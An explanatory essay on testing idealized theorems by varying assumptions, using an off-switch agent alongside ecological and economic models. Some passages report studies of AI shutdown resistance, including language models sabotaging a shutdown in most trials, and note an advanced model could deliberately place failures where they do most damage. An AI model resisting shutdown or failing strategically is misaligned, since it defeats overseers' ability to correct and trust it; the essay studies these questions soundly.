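# Robustness analysis of idealized models in AI alignment theory

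## What does it mean to test a theorem that has already been proved?

AI alignment theory uses mathematics to study how to make AI systems do what their designers want. Its theorems address questions such as when a machine will seek power and whether it will let people switch it off. Most describe agents that nobody could build, because the agents always find the best plan, have unlimited time to compute, or hold exactly the beliefs their evidence supports. Robustness analysis, a method that philosophers of science developed from population biology, means varying assumptions like these to see which conclusions stay the same.

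A model here is a simplified description of a system, exact enough to reason about mathematically. An idealization is an assumption the modeller deliberately makes despite knowing it is false of the real system. For example, a physics student can calculate how long a dropped object takes to reach the ground by ignoring air resistance. The algebra is the same for a stone and a feather, but the answer is useful only for the stone.

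A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. In a system that violates those assumptions, the conclusion may still hold, hold approximately, or be false, and the proof does not show which. Testing a proved theorem means accepting the derivation and examining what happens to the conclusion when an assumption fails.

Computers now check proofs, and have recently begun to write them, which makes it easier to see the gap between a valid proof and justified assumptions. For *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto (2026) translated five classical results of statistics into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. He stresses that this verifies only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so a theorem that assumes too much still passes. His five proofs used 32 conditions with mathematical content. His sources stated 22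 of them and silently relied on 9 more. In the remaining case, the usual proof applied a law of large numbers where the ordinary version of the law does not hold. The fix has long been known, and the results stand. Coretto chose the cases to illustrate mechanisms, so we can't extrapolate the proportions, but even these textbook theorems relied on assumptions that his sources left unstated.

He also recounts a dispute from September 2026, when OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow together with a version in Lean. Critics accepted the computer's check but argued that the theorem as stated in Lean establishes less than the paper claims.

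*Asking the Right Question* (2026), a post by a Stanford researcher, concludes that a human can skip the lines of a generated proof but has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. The post adds that nobody can check whether the universe is the kind of structure the theorems describe. In alignment theory, the problem is often the reverse. Researchers know that no real agent is optimal, but how much of a theorem's conclusion depends on assuming optimality is an open question.

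### An agent with an off switch

Alignment theorists often describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP specifies the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a numerical score for what happens. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every state. Its expected reward is the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward.

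Suppose an agent earns a reward of 10 if it finishes a task. With probability p somebody switches it off first, and it earns nothing. Before it starts, it can disable the switch at a cost of k. It has two policies to compare:

- leave the switch alone: expected reward 10 × (1 − p) = 10 − 10p
- disable the switch: expected reward 10 − k

Disabling the switch is the better policy exactly when 10p is greater than k. If p is 0.01, leaving the switch alone yields 9.9, so the agent disables it only if k, the loss from disabling it, is less than 0.1.

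If k is zero, disabling is the only optimal policy for any positive p, and "optimal agents disable their off switches" is a theorem. If k is positive, the same sentence is a threshold claim, true of some agents and false of others, depending on numbers that no proof supplies. Somebody would have to find out how likely the agent thinks an interruption is, and how large the drawbacks of tampering are for it, whether effort, delay, risk of detection or any penalty it learned in training.

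Much of the literature uses utility instead of reward. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an expected-utility maximizer chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. When the agent is unsure of the facts, theorists usually give it a prior belief and let it revise that belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the agent puts the odds at 1 to 99 that an operator means to switch it off, then sees the operator walk towards the switch, which is eleven times as likely if the operator means to switch it off than if not. The odds rise to 11 to 99, p goes from 0.01 to 0.1, and the agent will now accept a loss of up to 1 to disable the switch. An ideal Bayesian agent does this without error for every hypothesis at once, which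 is also impossible for any physical system.

Both p and k have counterparts in published results. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses a game between a human, who can press a robot's off switch, and the robot, which can disable the switch. The paper shows that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. This exception corresponds to p = 0 in the small example. A robot certain that its task is worth doing expects a perfectly rational human never to interrupt it, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch.

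The assumption that k = 0 closely resembles one in a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Thornley needs six assumptions to show that the agent reliably chooses prevention if it prefers what it predicts will follow when the button stays unpressed. One is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button, so it has no aversion to manipulation as such. Thorstad does not contest the other five assumptions, but observes that some natural responses to the theorem deny this one. He concludes that the existing arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe.

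A defender of the theorem could reasonably reply that the threshold depends on the stakes as well as on k. If the reward is 10,000 instead of 10, an agent with p = 0.01 will give up as much as 100 units of reward to disable the switch, so a mild aversion to tampering does little to restrain an agent with a great deal to lose. The threshold claim can still be alarming, and it has the advantage of being stated in terms of quantities that someone could try to measure or change.

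Some experiments on language models roughly do this. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 (none of them still current), resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time and o3 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. The instruction could loosely be read as a rise in k that took two models past the threshold but not the third. But it may instead have changed how the models interpreted their task, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how they should shut themselves down.

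### Mathiness

An author who proves the off-switch result for k = 0 and then writes about "optimal agents" in general is claiming more than the proof shows. In the economics paper *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, Romer (2015) called this style "mathiness". It mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly, which leaves room for slippage between verbal and formal statements and between theory and evidence. His example of tight links is Robert Solow's growth theory, where the word "capital" corresponds both to a variable in the equations and to machines and structures that people can count. His counterexample is a model with an input called "location", which has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing anyone could observe.

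Romer's most instructive case amounts to a failed robustness test. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll had a model in which economic growth settles at a positive rate, given a certain assumption about how knowledge is distributed at the start. The assumption is hard to justify, so they offered a substitute that they called observationally equivalent, in which knowledge starts out bounded and new knowledge arrives at a very low rate β. Romer showed that growth approaches the same positive rate if time goes to infinity first and β then goes to zero. But at any fixed date, growth goes to zero as β does. Since every observation happens at some date, the two models are not observationally equivalent, and the positive growth rate depends on the assumption that Lucas and Moll had hoped to avoid.

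Romer attributes mathiness to academic politics, but his diagnosis does not depend on that accusation about motives. He worries that readers who cannot tell mathiness from theory will stop checking the mathematics, and that authors will then stop doing the hard work of getting it right. His reasoning draws on the economics of used cars, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones pay less for all of them until the good ones leave the market.

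*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) brought the complaint to machine learning. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him early in his doctorate that a paper needed more equations, because equations convince reviewers. The paper criticizes "spurious theorems" that lend authority to empirical results without supporting a paper's main claims, and Steinhardt lists one of his own. Their best-known example comes from the paper that introduced Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks. That paper includes a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, roughly those with a single valley to descend into, although training neural networks is a non-convex problem. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but Adam remained in wide use because people had adopted it for how well it worked. The theorem is a pure case of decorative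 formalism, mathematics that adds no support to the claim a paper draws from it.

Relaxing a theorem's assumptions helps to distinguish useful idealization from decoration. When the argument depends on the mathematics, changing an assumption changes the conclusion in a way one can follow. For example, raising k from zero produces a threshold at 10p. If the conclusion survives the change, a new derivation shows why. If the theorem is decorative, one can alter its assumptions or delete it altogether without affecting how well the paper's main claim is supported. As a quicker check, Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work.

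These incentives remain. In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) criticizes a "complexity premium", where reviewers mistake intricate theory for depth, and theorems about idealized limits that rarely yield predictions about real networks. He advises authors to run at least one stress test, such as relaxing a key assumption.

Research on model collapse, the degradation of AI models that learn from the output of earlier models, shows why the advice is worth following. According to the position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), many studies concluded from one critical assumption that future generative models are doomed. Much of that work assumed that each generation's synthetic data replaces all the earlier data. The original derivations were correct, but when Matthias Gerstgrasser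 and colleagues (2024) let the data accumulate instead, the error in their mathematical model stayed below a fixed bound however many generations followed.

### Why prove theorems about agents that cannot exist?

None of this is an argument against idealized theorems as such. Alignment researchers who defend them do so because evidence of safety has to carry over to systems more capable than any yet tested, in situations unlike those of training, and preferably to the successors those systems help to build. If a failure could be irreversible, confidence in safety also has to be very high. Results from experiments on today's models can only be extrapolated to such cases, whereas a theorem covers every case that meets its conditions.

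A theorem can be useful even if its conditions do not hold exactly. For example, a proof that a program accepts correction in a Newtonian world could be strong evidence that it would do so in our quantum world, depending on which features of physics the proof used. When a theorem does not apply, one can also identify which of its conditions fail. Some theorems about rational choice require an agent to rank all its options and never change its preferences. Humans do neither, so those two conditions are places to look for an explanation when the theorems mispredict human behaviour.

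The main objection is that people who work on theorems forget how many ways their assumptions can fail in the real world, and that a variable the theorem leaves out may matter more than all those it contains. For example, a proof that a training process yields a safe system might describe training with differential equations, which treat learning as a smooth flow. Actual training proceeds in small jumps, and at a point where small differences matter, a jump could take the network down a different path from the one in the proof, even though every line of the proof is correct. Some critics go further and would put the effort into gaining more chances to try, observe and correct, because something unexpected will happen whatever anyone has proved.

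Defenders answer that a theorem is badly chosen if the world does not meet its conditions. They propose starting from weak conditions, testing the results against experiments and building up from there. This is sensible, but it requires a way to tell which unmet conditions matter. Defenders also concede that proofs matter less where trial and error is safe. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how many chances there will be to learn from mistakes, and a theorem cannot settle that question.

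In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says it wants "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data and training time. Experiments would then need to show that real training comes close enough. The team thinks experiments on current models may be too weak on their own, and complete formal verification may be too hard.

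The agenda also identifies an assumption that could undermine such a guarantee. Learning theory usually guarantees success in all but a small fraction ε of cases, and treats the failures as random. If ε is one in a thousand, a million answers contain about a thousand bad ones. Most of these might do little harm if they were scattered at random, but a sufficiently advanced model could, with the same error rate, choose to fail where the failures do the most damage.

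### Survival, weakening and failure

When an assumption changes, the conclusion can hold, hold in a weaker form, or fail. All three outcomes are possible for the conclusion about the off-switch agent, depending on which assumption changes.

Suppose k stays at zero, but the task is worth any positive amount R instead of 10, and the attempt to disable the switch works only with probability q. The attempt then raises the expected reward by R × p × q, which is positive whenever all three numbers are. The agent still tries to disable the switch, so the result doesn't depend on the size of the reward or on a perfectly reliable method of tampering.

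Making k positive weakens the conclusion to the threshold claim, and so does making the agent less exacting. Suppose the agent settles for any policy whose expected reward is within 0.2 of the best. If p is 0.01 and tampering is free, the two policies differ by only 0.1 in expected reward, so the agent may choose either. The conclusion is then only that the agent may disable the switch, though the original conclusion holds again once p exceeds 0.02.

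The theorem's conclusion can fail if the agent doesn't know what the task is worth. Suppose its reward is the task's value to the human, which it believes is 10 with probability 0.99 and −90 with probability 0.01. The human knows the true value and presses the off switch exactly when the task is harmful, so the chance of shutdown is still 0.01. Leaving the switch alone gives the agent an expected reward of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, because the human stops the harmful task and the agent then gets zero. Disabling the switch lowers the expected reward to 9.9 − 0.9 = 9. The optimal agent therefore leaves the switch alone, even though disabling it carries no penalty.

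## How did robustness analysis begin, and how is it done?

Varying one assumption at a time, as in the off-switch example, became a named method in population biology in the 1960s. Physicists can often manage without it because they have a fuller theory to check a simplified model against. Someone who ignores air resistance when timing a falling stone, for example, can use the fuller theory to calculate the error. Ecologists had no such theory, and neither do people who prove theorems about AI agents.

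In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Richard Levins (1966) estimated that a faithful model of interacting, evolving species would need perhaps 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. No computer of the time could solve the equations, and the solution would have been too complicated to mean anything to a biologist. Levins therefore simplified his models, but then he could not be sure whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications. He proposed looking for truth at "the intersection of independent lies" by treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and checking whether they lead to similar results.

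His main example is the claim that species evolve broad niches, meaning that they cope with a wide range of conditions, when their environment is uncertain. In one of his models, a species divides a fixed amount of fitness (roughly, surviving offspring per parent) among conditions. Suppose it has 2 units to divide between wet and dry, and 60% of its environment is wet. A generalist puts 1 into each, and a specialist puts 1.8 into wet and 0.2 into dry. If wet and dry patches are so close together that every animal passes through many of both, fitness averages out to 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.16 for the specialist and 1 for the generalist. If whole years are wet or dry instead, growth multiplies from year to year. The specialist's population then shrinks by about a quarter in a typical year, because 1.8^0.6 × 0.2^0.4 is about 0.75, while the generalist's stays the same size.

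Levins reached the same conclusion with a model that has only two habitats and lets each type of animal tolerate some deviation from its preferred conditions. But both models assume that a population moves towards whatever would be best for it, and neither includes genes. He therefore built a third model, with a single gene in two variants, to see whether natural selection would produce the same result. When the habitats differed enough, uncertainty again favoured a mixed population. He chose this model because it drops an assumption the other two share, which makes it a better test of the conclusion than another model of the same kind.

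Levins also gave an example of a result that fails, a theorem he called "fragile", which says that species with a high growth rate r have smaller average populations. He wrote that it follows from the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, in which a population x grows towards a carrying capacity K, the largest number the environment can support. Egbert Leigh had also derived it for a system of many predators and prey, so two rather different models agreed. Levins traced the agreement to an unintended effect of how r was defined, which is that a high r also makes a population crash faster when it is too large. When he added a term −px for losses to outside predators, the result could reverse, because the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If K is 100 and p is 0.2, the population settles at 60 when r is 0.5 and at 80 when r is 1.

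The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea beyond models to measurements and experiments. He called a thing robust if it stays the same under several ways of deriving or detecting it that are at least partly independent. He warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people assume independence on too little evidence. The agreement between the logistic equation and Leigh's system is an example, since both results came from the same unintended feature. A separate dispute is whether agreement among false models is ever evidence about the world.

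### Weisberg's four steps

Levins said little about the procedure in general. Michael Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, reconstructed it in four steps, some of which modellers can carry out at the same time:

1. Compare a varied group of models and look for a result they have in common.
2. Find the structure that the models share and that produces the result.
3. Interpret the structure and the result as claims about the world, for example by deciding what a variable stands for in a real population.
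4. Change the situation further to find out what breaks the link between them.

The analysis produces a robust theorem, which states that, other things equal, the common result will follow if the common structure is present. "Other things equal" is a placeholder at first, and the fourth step can gradually replace it with a list of exceptions. Because the theorem is conditional, researchers need to find out whether the system has the structure and whether some other cause interferes before using the theorem to predict anything.

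### The Volterra principle

Weisberg's example began with fish. As Räz (2017) recounts in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and the statistics shifted towards predatory fish. When fishing returned to its pre-war intensity, they shifted back. Critics later disputed the data, but the mathematician Vito Volterra looked for an explanation in a simple model, which Alfred Lotka devised independently:

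dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r when nothing eats them. Each predator catches prey at rate aV, so it catches more when prey are plentiful. Each prey eaten adds b new predators, and predators die at rate m.

The number of prey stays constant when r = aP, and the number of predators stays constant when baV = m. With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, both stay constant at P = r/a = 10 and V = m/(ab) = 10. Populations that start anywhere else circle around this balance point forever.

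Their averages are nevertheless exactly 10 and 10. The predator population grows at a rate of baV − m per predator. Over a full cycle the population returns to its starting size, so this rate must average zero, which means V must average m/(ab). By the same reasoning for the prey, P averages r/a.

A pesticide that harms both species might lower r to 0.8 and raise m to 0.7. The average number of predators would then fall to 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the average number of prey would rise to 0.7/0.05 = 14. Predators that die faster need more prey to keep up their numbers, and prey that multiply more slowly can support fewer predators. The Volterra principle is that harming both species in this way raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. Fishing also harms both predators and prey, so a wartime lull in fishing should favour the predators.

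The model is badly wrong in at least one respect, since its prey would multiply without limit if the predators disappeared. Adding a carrying capacity K changes the prey equation to dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K) − aVP. The predators' equation does not change, so the balance point still has 10 prey before the pesticide and 14 after it. The number of predators at that point is now (r/a)(1 − V/K), which for K = 100 is 10 × 0.9 = 9 before the pesticide and 8 × 0.86 = 6.88 after it.

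| | No carrying capacity | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prey, before and after pesticide | 10 → 14 | 10 → 14 |
| Predators, before and after pesticide | 10 → 8 | 9 → 6.88 |
| Predators per prey animal | 1 → 0.57 | 0.9 → 0.49 |
| Long-run behaviour | Endless cycles | Cycles die away |

The last row shows a fragile result in the same model. In the original equations, the cycles go on forever, and their size depends on the starting numbers. Adding a carrying capacity makes the populations spiral in to the balance point. Close to that point, the swings shrink at a rate of rV/(2K). Before the pesticide, this rate is 0.05 per unit of time, so the swings halve about every 14 units, or one and a half cycles.

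This rate is positive for any finite K, so even slight crowding eventually ends the cycles. But if K is 10,000, the swings take about 1,400 units of time to halve, and they shrink by only about 4% over ten cycles. A paper's claim that the populations cycle forever is therefore fragile, but the weaker claim that they cycle for a long time holds if crowding is weak enough.

### Finding the common structure

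The numbers in the table complete only the first step. For the second, Weisberg adopts an ecology textbook's explanation that the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, instead use the condition that the two species are negatively coupled, meaning that more predators lead to fewer prey and more prey lead to more predators. Under this condition, they argued, a poison that harms both species will, other things equal, increase the number of prey and reduce the number of predators.

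Räz showed that this condition is not enough. He replaced the specific formulas with two general functions of the number of prey, V, where f(V) describes the prey's growth per head and p(V) describes how much each predator catches. At the balance point, the number of predators per prey animal is proportional to r × f(V)/m. The pesticide lowers r and raises m. It also raises V, because predators that die faster have to catch more, and they catch more when there are more prey. If f stays level or falls as the prey become more numerous, each of these changes lowers the ratio or leaves it unchanged, and the principle follows. This proof covers the original model, the model with a carrying capacity, and a third in which predators can eat only so much.

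It also shows where the principle fails. The prey population might grow faster per head as it gets larger, at least while prey are scarce. With the pesticide in the example, the ratio of predators to prey would rise if f increased by more than 75% between 10 and 14 prey. Negative coupling does not prevent this, because it concerns how the species affect each other, and f concerns only the prey. The models Weisberg compared all assumed that f never rises, so comparing them could not show that this assumption mattered.

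Räz found another gap in the model where predators can eat only a limited amount. Its populations can cycle permanently, and their averages need not then match the balance point, which is all that the algebra describes. The averaging argument from the original model fixes the predators' average catch, but this determines the average number of prey only if the catch rises in proportion to the prey, which it doesn't when predators can get full. The principle may still hold for the averages, but it needs another argument.

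### What to vary

Weisberg and Reisman distinguish three kinds of robustness according to what the modeller changes. A model's result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the values of the model's parameters change. In Volterra's original model, this can be seen directly from the formulas r/a and m/(ab), since any fall in r reduces the predators and any rise in m increases the prey. When there is no formula, the modeller has to try many values. *Robustness analysis* by Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) gives the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups move around a checkerboard. Even if they want only a third of their neighbours to come from their own group, they end up in homogeneous neighbourhoods. Testing the parameter robustness of this result means changing the size of the board or population and running the model again.

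Structural robustness means that a result still holds when the mechanism changes, such as when a carrying capacity is added. How the pesticide is modeled is also a structural choice. If it kills prey at a constant rate of 0.2 per head instead of lowering r, the original model doesn't change. The principle still holds in the model with K = 100, but that model now has 6.6 predators instead of 6.88.

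Representational robustness means that a result survives a change in the kind of model. Weisberg and Reisman replaced the differential equations with computer simulations of individual animals, which follow partly random rules in discrete steps of space and time. Nobody can solve such a model with algebra, so they ran it instead. In their first simulation, one or both species died out under every setting they tried. When they added a carrying capacity, both species survived and the principle reappeared.

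Houkes and Vaesen (2012), in *Robust!*, object that this was not much of a test. When the first simulation failed, Weisberg and Reisman discarded it rather than doubt the principle, and looked for one that worked. They were therefore using the principle as a design specification for the new model. Their objection is partly fair. Weisberg and Reisman needed both species to survive in order to compare their populations, and a simulation in which both survived could still have contradicted the principle. But ecologists already regarded the principle as well documented, so Weisberg and Reisman would probably have discarded a simulation that contradicted it too.

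All three kinds of change can be applied to the off-switch agent. Varying the chance of a shutdown or the cost of tampering tests parameter robustness. Making the agent unsure what its task is worth is a structural change, and it was enough to make the agent leave the switch alone. A representational change would be to train a neural network on the same problem and observe its behavior, rather than assume that it follows an optimal policy.

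A result can survive each change to a model separately but fail when the changes are combined. Suppose the agent's reward is 10, the chance of shutdown is 1%, and tampering with the switch reduces the reward by 0.08. Disabling the switch raises the expected reward by 0.1 before that reduction, so the agent disables it. If the attempt works only 90% of the time, the gain is 0.09, which still exceeds 0.08. If the attempt always works but the chance of shutdown is only 0.85%, the gain is 0.085, which is also enough. With both changes, the gain is 0.0765, and the agent leaves the switch alone.

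Räz raises a similar problem for whole idealizations. A result may follow in one model that drops idealization A and in another that drops idealization B, but not in any model that drops both, because the derivation needs at least one of them. He therefore recommends looking for one general model when several models of the same mathematical type give the same result by similar derivations. His proof about predators and prey is an example. Finding a general model is rarely possible when the models use different kinds of mathematics, as equations and simulations do.

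### When the result does not reappear

When ten models give the same result, it may come from the structure they are meant to share or from another shared assumption that nobody has noticed. An eleventh success helps only if the new model lacks the unnoticed assumption, which is hard to arrange deliberately. A failure is often easier to interpret. If two models differ in a single assumption and only one yields the result, that assumption makes the difference, at least given everything else in those models. For example, adding a carrying capacity stops the endless cycles, which identifies unlimited growth as their source. Levins added a term for outside predators and showed that his theorem about growth rates depended on there being none.

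Failures to reproduce a result are harder to interpret when the models have little in common, but they can reveal more. Houkes and colleagues describe an example from the study of scientific communities. Kevin Zollman (2010) modelled scientists who choose between theories much as a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, and who learn from one another's results. In his model, a community that shares less information can be more likely to settle on the better theory, because it takes longer to abandon the alternatives. Models in which scientists instead search a landscape of possible solutions supported his findings. Then AnneMarie Borg and colleagues simulated scientists who exchange arguments, and could not reproduce Zollman's findings. They traced the difference to assumptions that their model made and the earlier ones did not. The earlier findings still hold in the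 models that produced them, but researchers now know more about the kind of inquiry to which they apply.

Such a failure doesn't automatically count against the original result, because the new model may be defective. In Weisberg and Reisman's first simulation, the animals died out before a pesticide could affect their relative numbers, so the simulation could not test the principle. A modeller can guard against this by deciding beforehand what a replacement model must do to count as a test, such as keeping both species alive. If the replacement meets that standard and the result still does not appear, the modeller can restore the original assumptions one at a time, and then in combination, until the result appears.

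## Can agreement among false models count as evidence?

Levins treated agreement among models as a guide to the truth while admitting that every one of the models was false. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober thought he was claiming too much. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) considered what follows when several models all imply a result R:

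- If the modeller knows that at least one of the models is true, R must be true.
- If the modeller knows that all of them are false, R may be true or false.
- If the modeller doesn't know whether any of them is true, R remains unproved.

False premises can lead to true or false conclusions. "All whales are fish, and all fish breathe air" correctly implies that whales breathe air, while "all whales are fish, and all fish have gills" wrongly implies that whales have gills. Agreement therefore guarantees R only when we already know that the group contains a true model, and modellers who idealize on purpose usually know that it doesn't.

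Adding models does not help if none of them is true. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen illustrate this with a version of Schelling's segregation model in which residents look further than their immediate neighbours. Suppose a result holds however far residents look. This agreement guarantees the result for a real city only if one of the models is right about that city. They may all be wrong about something else, such as how residents choose where to move.

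Orzack and Sober also warned that agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks" rather than the world. Two newspapers that print the same agency report do not confirm each other, and models of the same phenomenon nearly always share a source too. Varying the parameters leaves the structure fixed, and modellers who vary the structure usually keep the same mathematical technique.

### From a result to a conditional

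Levins (1993) objected in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that they had sorted models into true and false, when most are partly both. He divided each model into a common part C, which the modeller believes or wants to test, and a variable part V, which differs from model to model. If C implies a result R when combined with each V, and the V's cover every possibility, then C implies R by itself.

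For example, let C be the assumption that the off-switch agent knows what its task is worth, maximizes expected reward, faces some chance of shutdown, and has a way of tampering that can work and carries no penalty. The agent tampers both when tampering always works and when it sometimes fails. These two cases cover every possibility, so C alone implies tampering.

Biologists can rarely list every possibility. Levins thought that the more possibilities the models cover, the more confident one can be that C *usually* implies R. He considered this kind of conclusion dull as mathematics but possibly good biology. The weak point is deciding which possibilities are plausible enough to include. For example, Weisberg's predator-prey models left out the case in which Räz found that the Volterra principle can fail.

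The reply also changes the conclusion that agreement is supposed to support. Orzack and Sober attacked the inference to R, while Levins defended the inference to "if C, then R". Reaching R from there requires showing that C is true, which Levins agreed takes observation, first in choosing the common part and later in testing its predictions.

Weisberg tried to explain how to get from a conditional about equations to one about animals. He appealed to "low-level confirmation", the evidence that a kind of mathematics can represent a kind of system at all. Suppose a biologist watches a population grow logistically for 20 generations. She can't be sure that it will go on doing so, but she can be almost sure that *if* it does, the logistic equation will predict its size, because the equation has represented such growth accurately in the past. On this view, robustness analysis finds conditionals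 worth believing, and the past success of the mathematics in representing such systems confirms them.

Weisberg also made the bolder claim that if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon shares a structure, the phenomenon very likely has that structure too. Houkes and Vaesen reject this. They imagine a family of models in which springs connect objects on a frictionless plane. A modeller can try every strength of spring, and all the models may reproduce some observed motion, but this gives no reason to believe that the real surface is frictionless. They also ask what low-level confirmation covers. If it covers differential equations in general, it gives no reason to trust the particular equations in the models, and if it covers those particular equations, they were already credible before anyone compared the models. Houkes and Vaesen are right to reject the bolder claim, because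 modellers themselves put the shared structure into the models.

### Clearing an assumption of suspicion

A more modest defence comes from economics. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, distinguish substantive assumptions, which describe the mechanism, from tractability assumptions, which modellers make only to make the mathematics solvable. In their example, economists find that businesses cluster in a few places when economies of scale are large, market power is strong and transport is cheap. Some models assume that transport costs rise in a straight line with distance. Others assume that a fraction of the goods melts on the way, as if they were icebergs. Both assumptions are false, but both include the realistic assumption that sending things further costs more. If businesses cluster in both kinds of model, it would be a coincidence if a different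 false assumption had produced the result in each.

Removing a suspicion like this makes the conclusion more credible, provided that the substantive assumptions are reasonably realistic. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not call this gain empirical confirmation, but they argue that it matters because scientists have to judge assumptions before they run any test. Scientists would not spend money testing a prediction derived from an absurd premise, for example.

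They were answering Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, who had argued in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that robustness analysis is a method of discovery and does not confirm anything, because some false assumptions always remain and any of them could be producing the result. One of their examples is the revenue equivalence theorem, which states that different kinds of auction bring in the same expected revenue. The theorem holds under many changes to its assumptions but fails when bidders' valuations depend on one another.

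Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that no model except reality itself is free of falsehood. By such a standard, a model with a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They say robustness analysis worked in the auction case because it revealed what the theorem depends on. This is fair, but an economist who happened to try only the other changes would have found that the theorem held every time. Kuorikoski and colleagues rely on the wider community to prevent this, because researchers have an incentive to show that their rivals' results are fragile. Their defence is therefore weaker in a field where few people have the time or motive to challenge a theorem.

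In practice, modellers cannot always replace tractability assumptions one at a time, a difficulty Chiara Lisciandra raised in 2017. In the original predator-prey model, a modeller who changes how the predators' catch depends on the number of prey can no longer use the averaging argument. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen note that the dependence goes both ways, since the mathematics limits how one can describe a mechanism, and a new mechanism can make the mathematics unsolvable. The untested assumptions will therefore tend to be the ones the derivation depends on, which are also the ones most worth suspecting.

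Independence was also a problem. In 2010 Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni proposed that learning that R follows from the core and one false assumption should not change anyone's expectation that R follows from the core and a different false assumption. Margherita Harris objected that it obviously should, because both derivations use the core and the first success makes the core look more important. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts her criticism but denies that it matters for small gains in confidence. High confidence, however, would require showing that R is independent of every false assumption.

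Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, replaces independence with the elimination of rival explanations. On his account, a new model can add support if it can distinguish the favoured explanation of the agreement from a rival that the earlier models did not rule out, such as a shared assumption that produced the result. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of support. The method can eliminate only rivals that someone has thought of and found a way to test.

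### Learning from a tautology

Orzack and Sober renewed their criticism in 2025, with Brian McLoone, in *The Epistemic Status of Derivational Robustness*. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, reports their argument that the existing defences all treat a tautology as evidence. If a model implies R, then "this model implies R" is a logical truth, just like "1,003 is 17 times 59". Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, which amounts to assuming that reasoners are logically omniscient. Learning such a truth cannot change any other belief, because for any hypothesis H and tautology T, P(H given T) = P(H and T)/P(T) = P(H)/1 = P(H).

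Real people learn from logic. Few know offhand whether 1,003 is prime, but they can learn that it isn't by dividing it by 17. Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) examined the difficulty this creates for Bayesian theories of evidence. The objection therefore depends on an idealization too, that people already know every logical truth, and McLoone and his co-authors invited proposals that do without it.

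Lehtinen offers two rules for reasoners who are not logically omniscient. They govern p(R|X), which here means how strongly a modeller believes that assumption X is needed to derive R:

1. **Derivational Confirmation Rule:** if someone derives R from a set of identified assumptions that includes X, and nobody has derived R from that exact set before, p(R|X) rises.
2. **Derivational Disconfirmation Rule:** if someone derives R from a set of identified assumptions that does not include X, p(R|X) falls, or drops to zero.

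Agreement among false models can count as evidence for a result R only if two conditions hold. The modeller must not already know that one of the assumptions implies R by itself, and the new derivation must reach R without at least one assumption that the modeller had seriously suspected was necessary.

The two rules must be used together. Adding "the moon is made of green cheese" to a valid derivation of R gives a new set of assumptions that also implies R. Under the confirmation rule alone, the added assumption would seem important, but the disconfirmation rule sets its value at zero because R follows without it.

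If modellers first use X to derive R and then derive R without it, they know that R does not need X, and p(R|X) falls to zero. It falls only part of the way if X was never in the models. Schelling, for example, derived segregation from a model that left out racism in city planning. His success makes racist planning a somewhat less likely cause of segregation in a real city, but does not rule it out.

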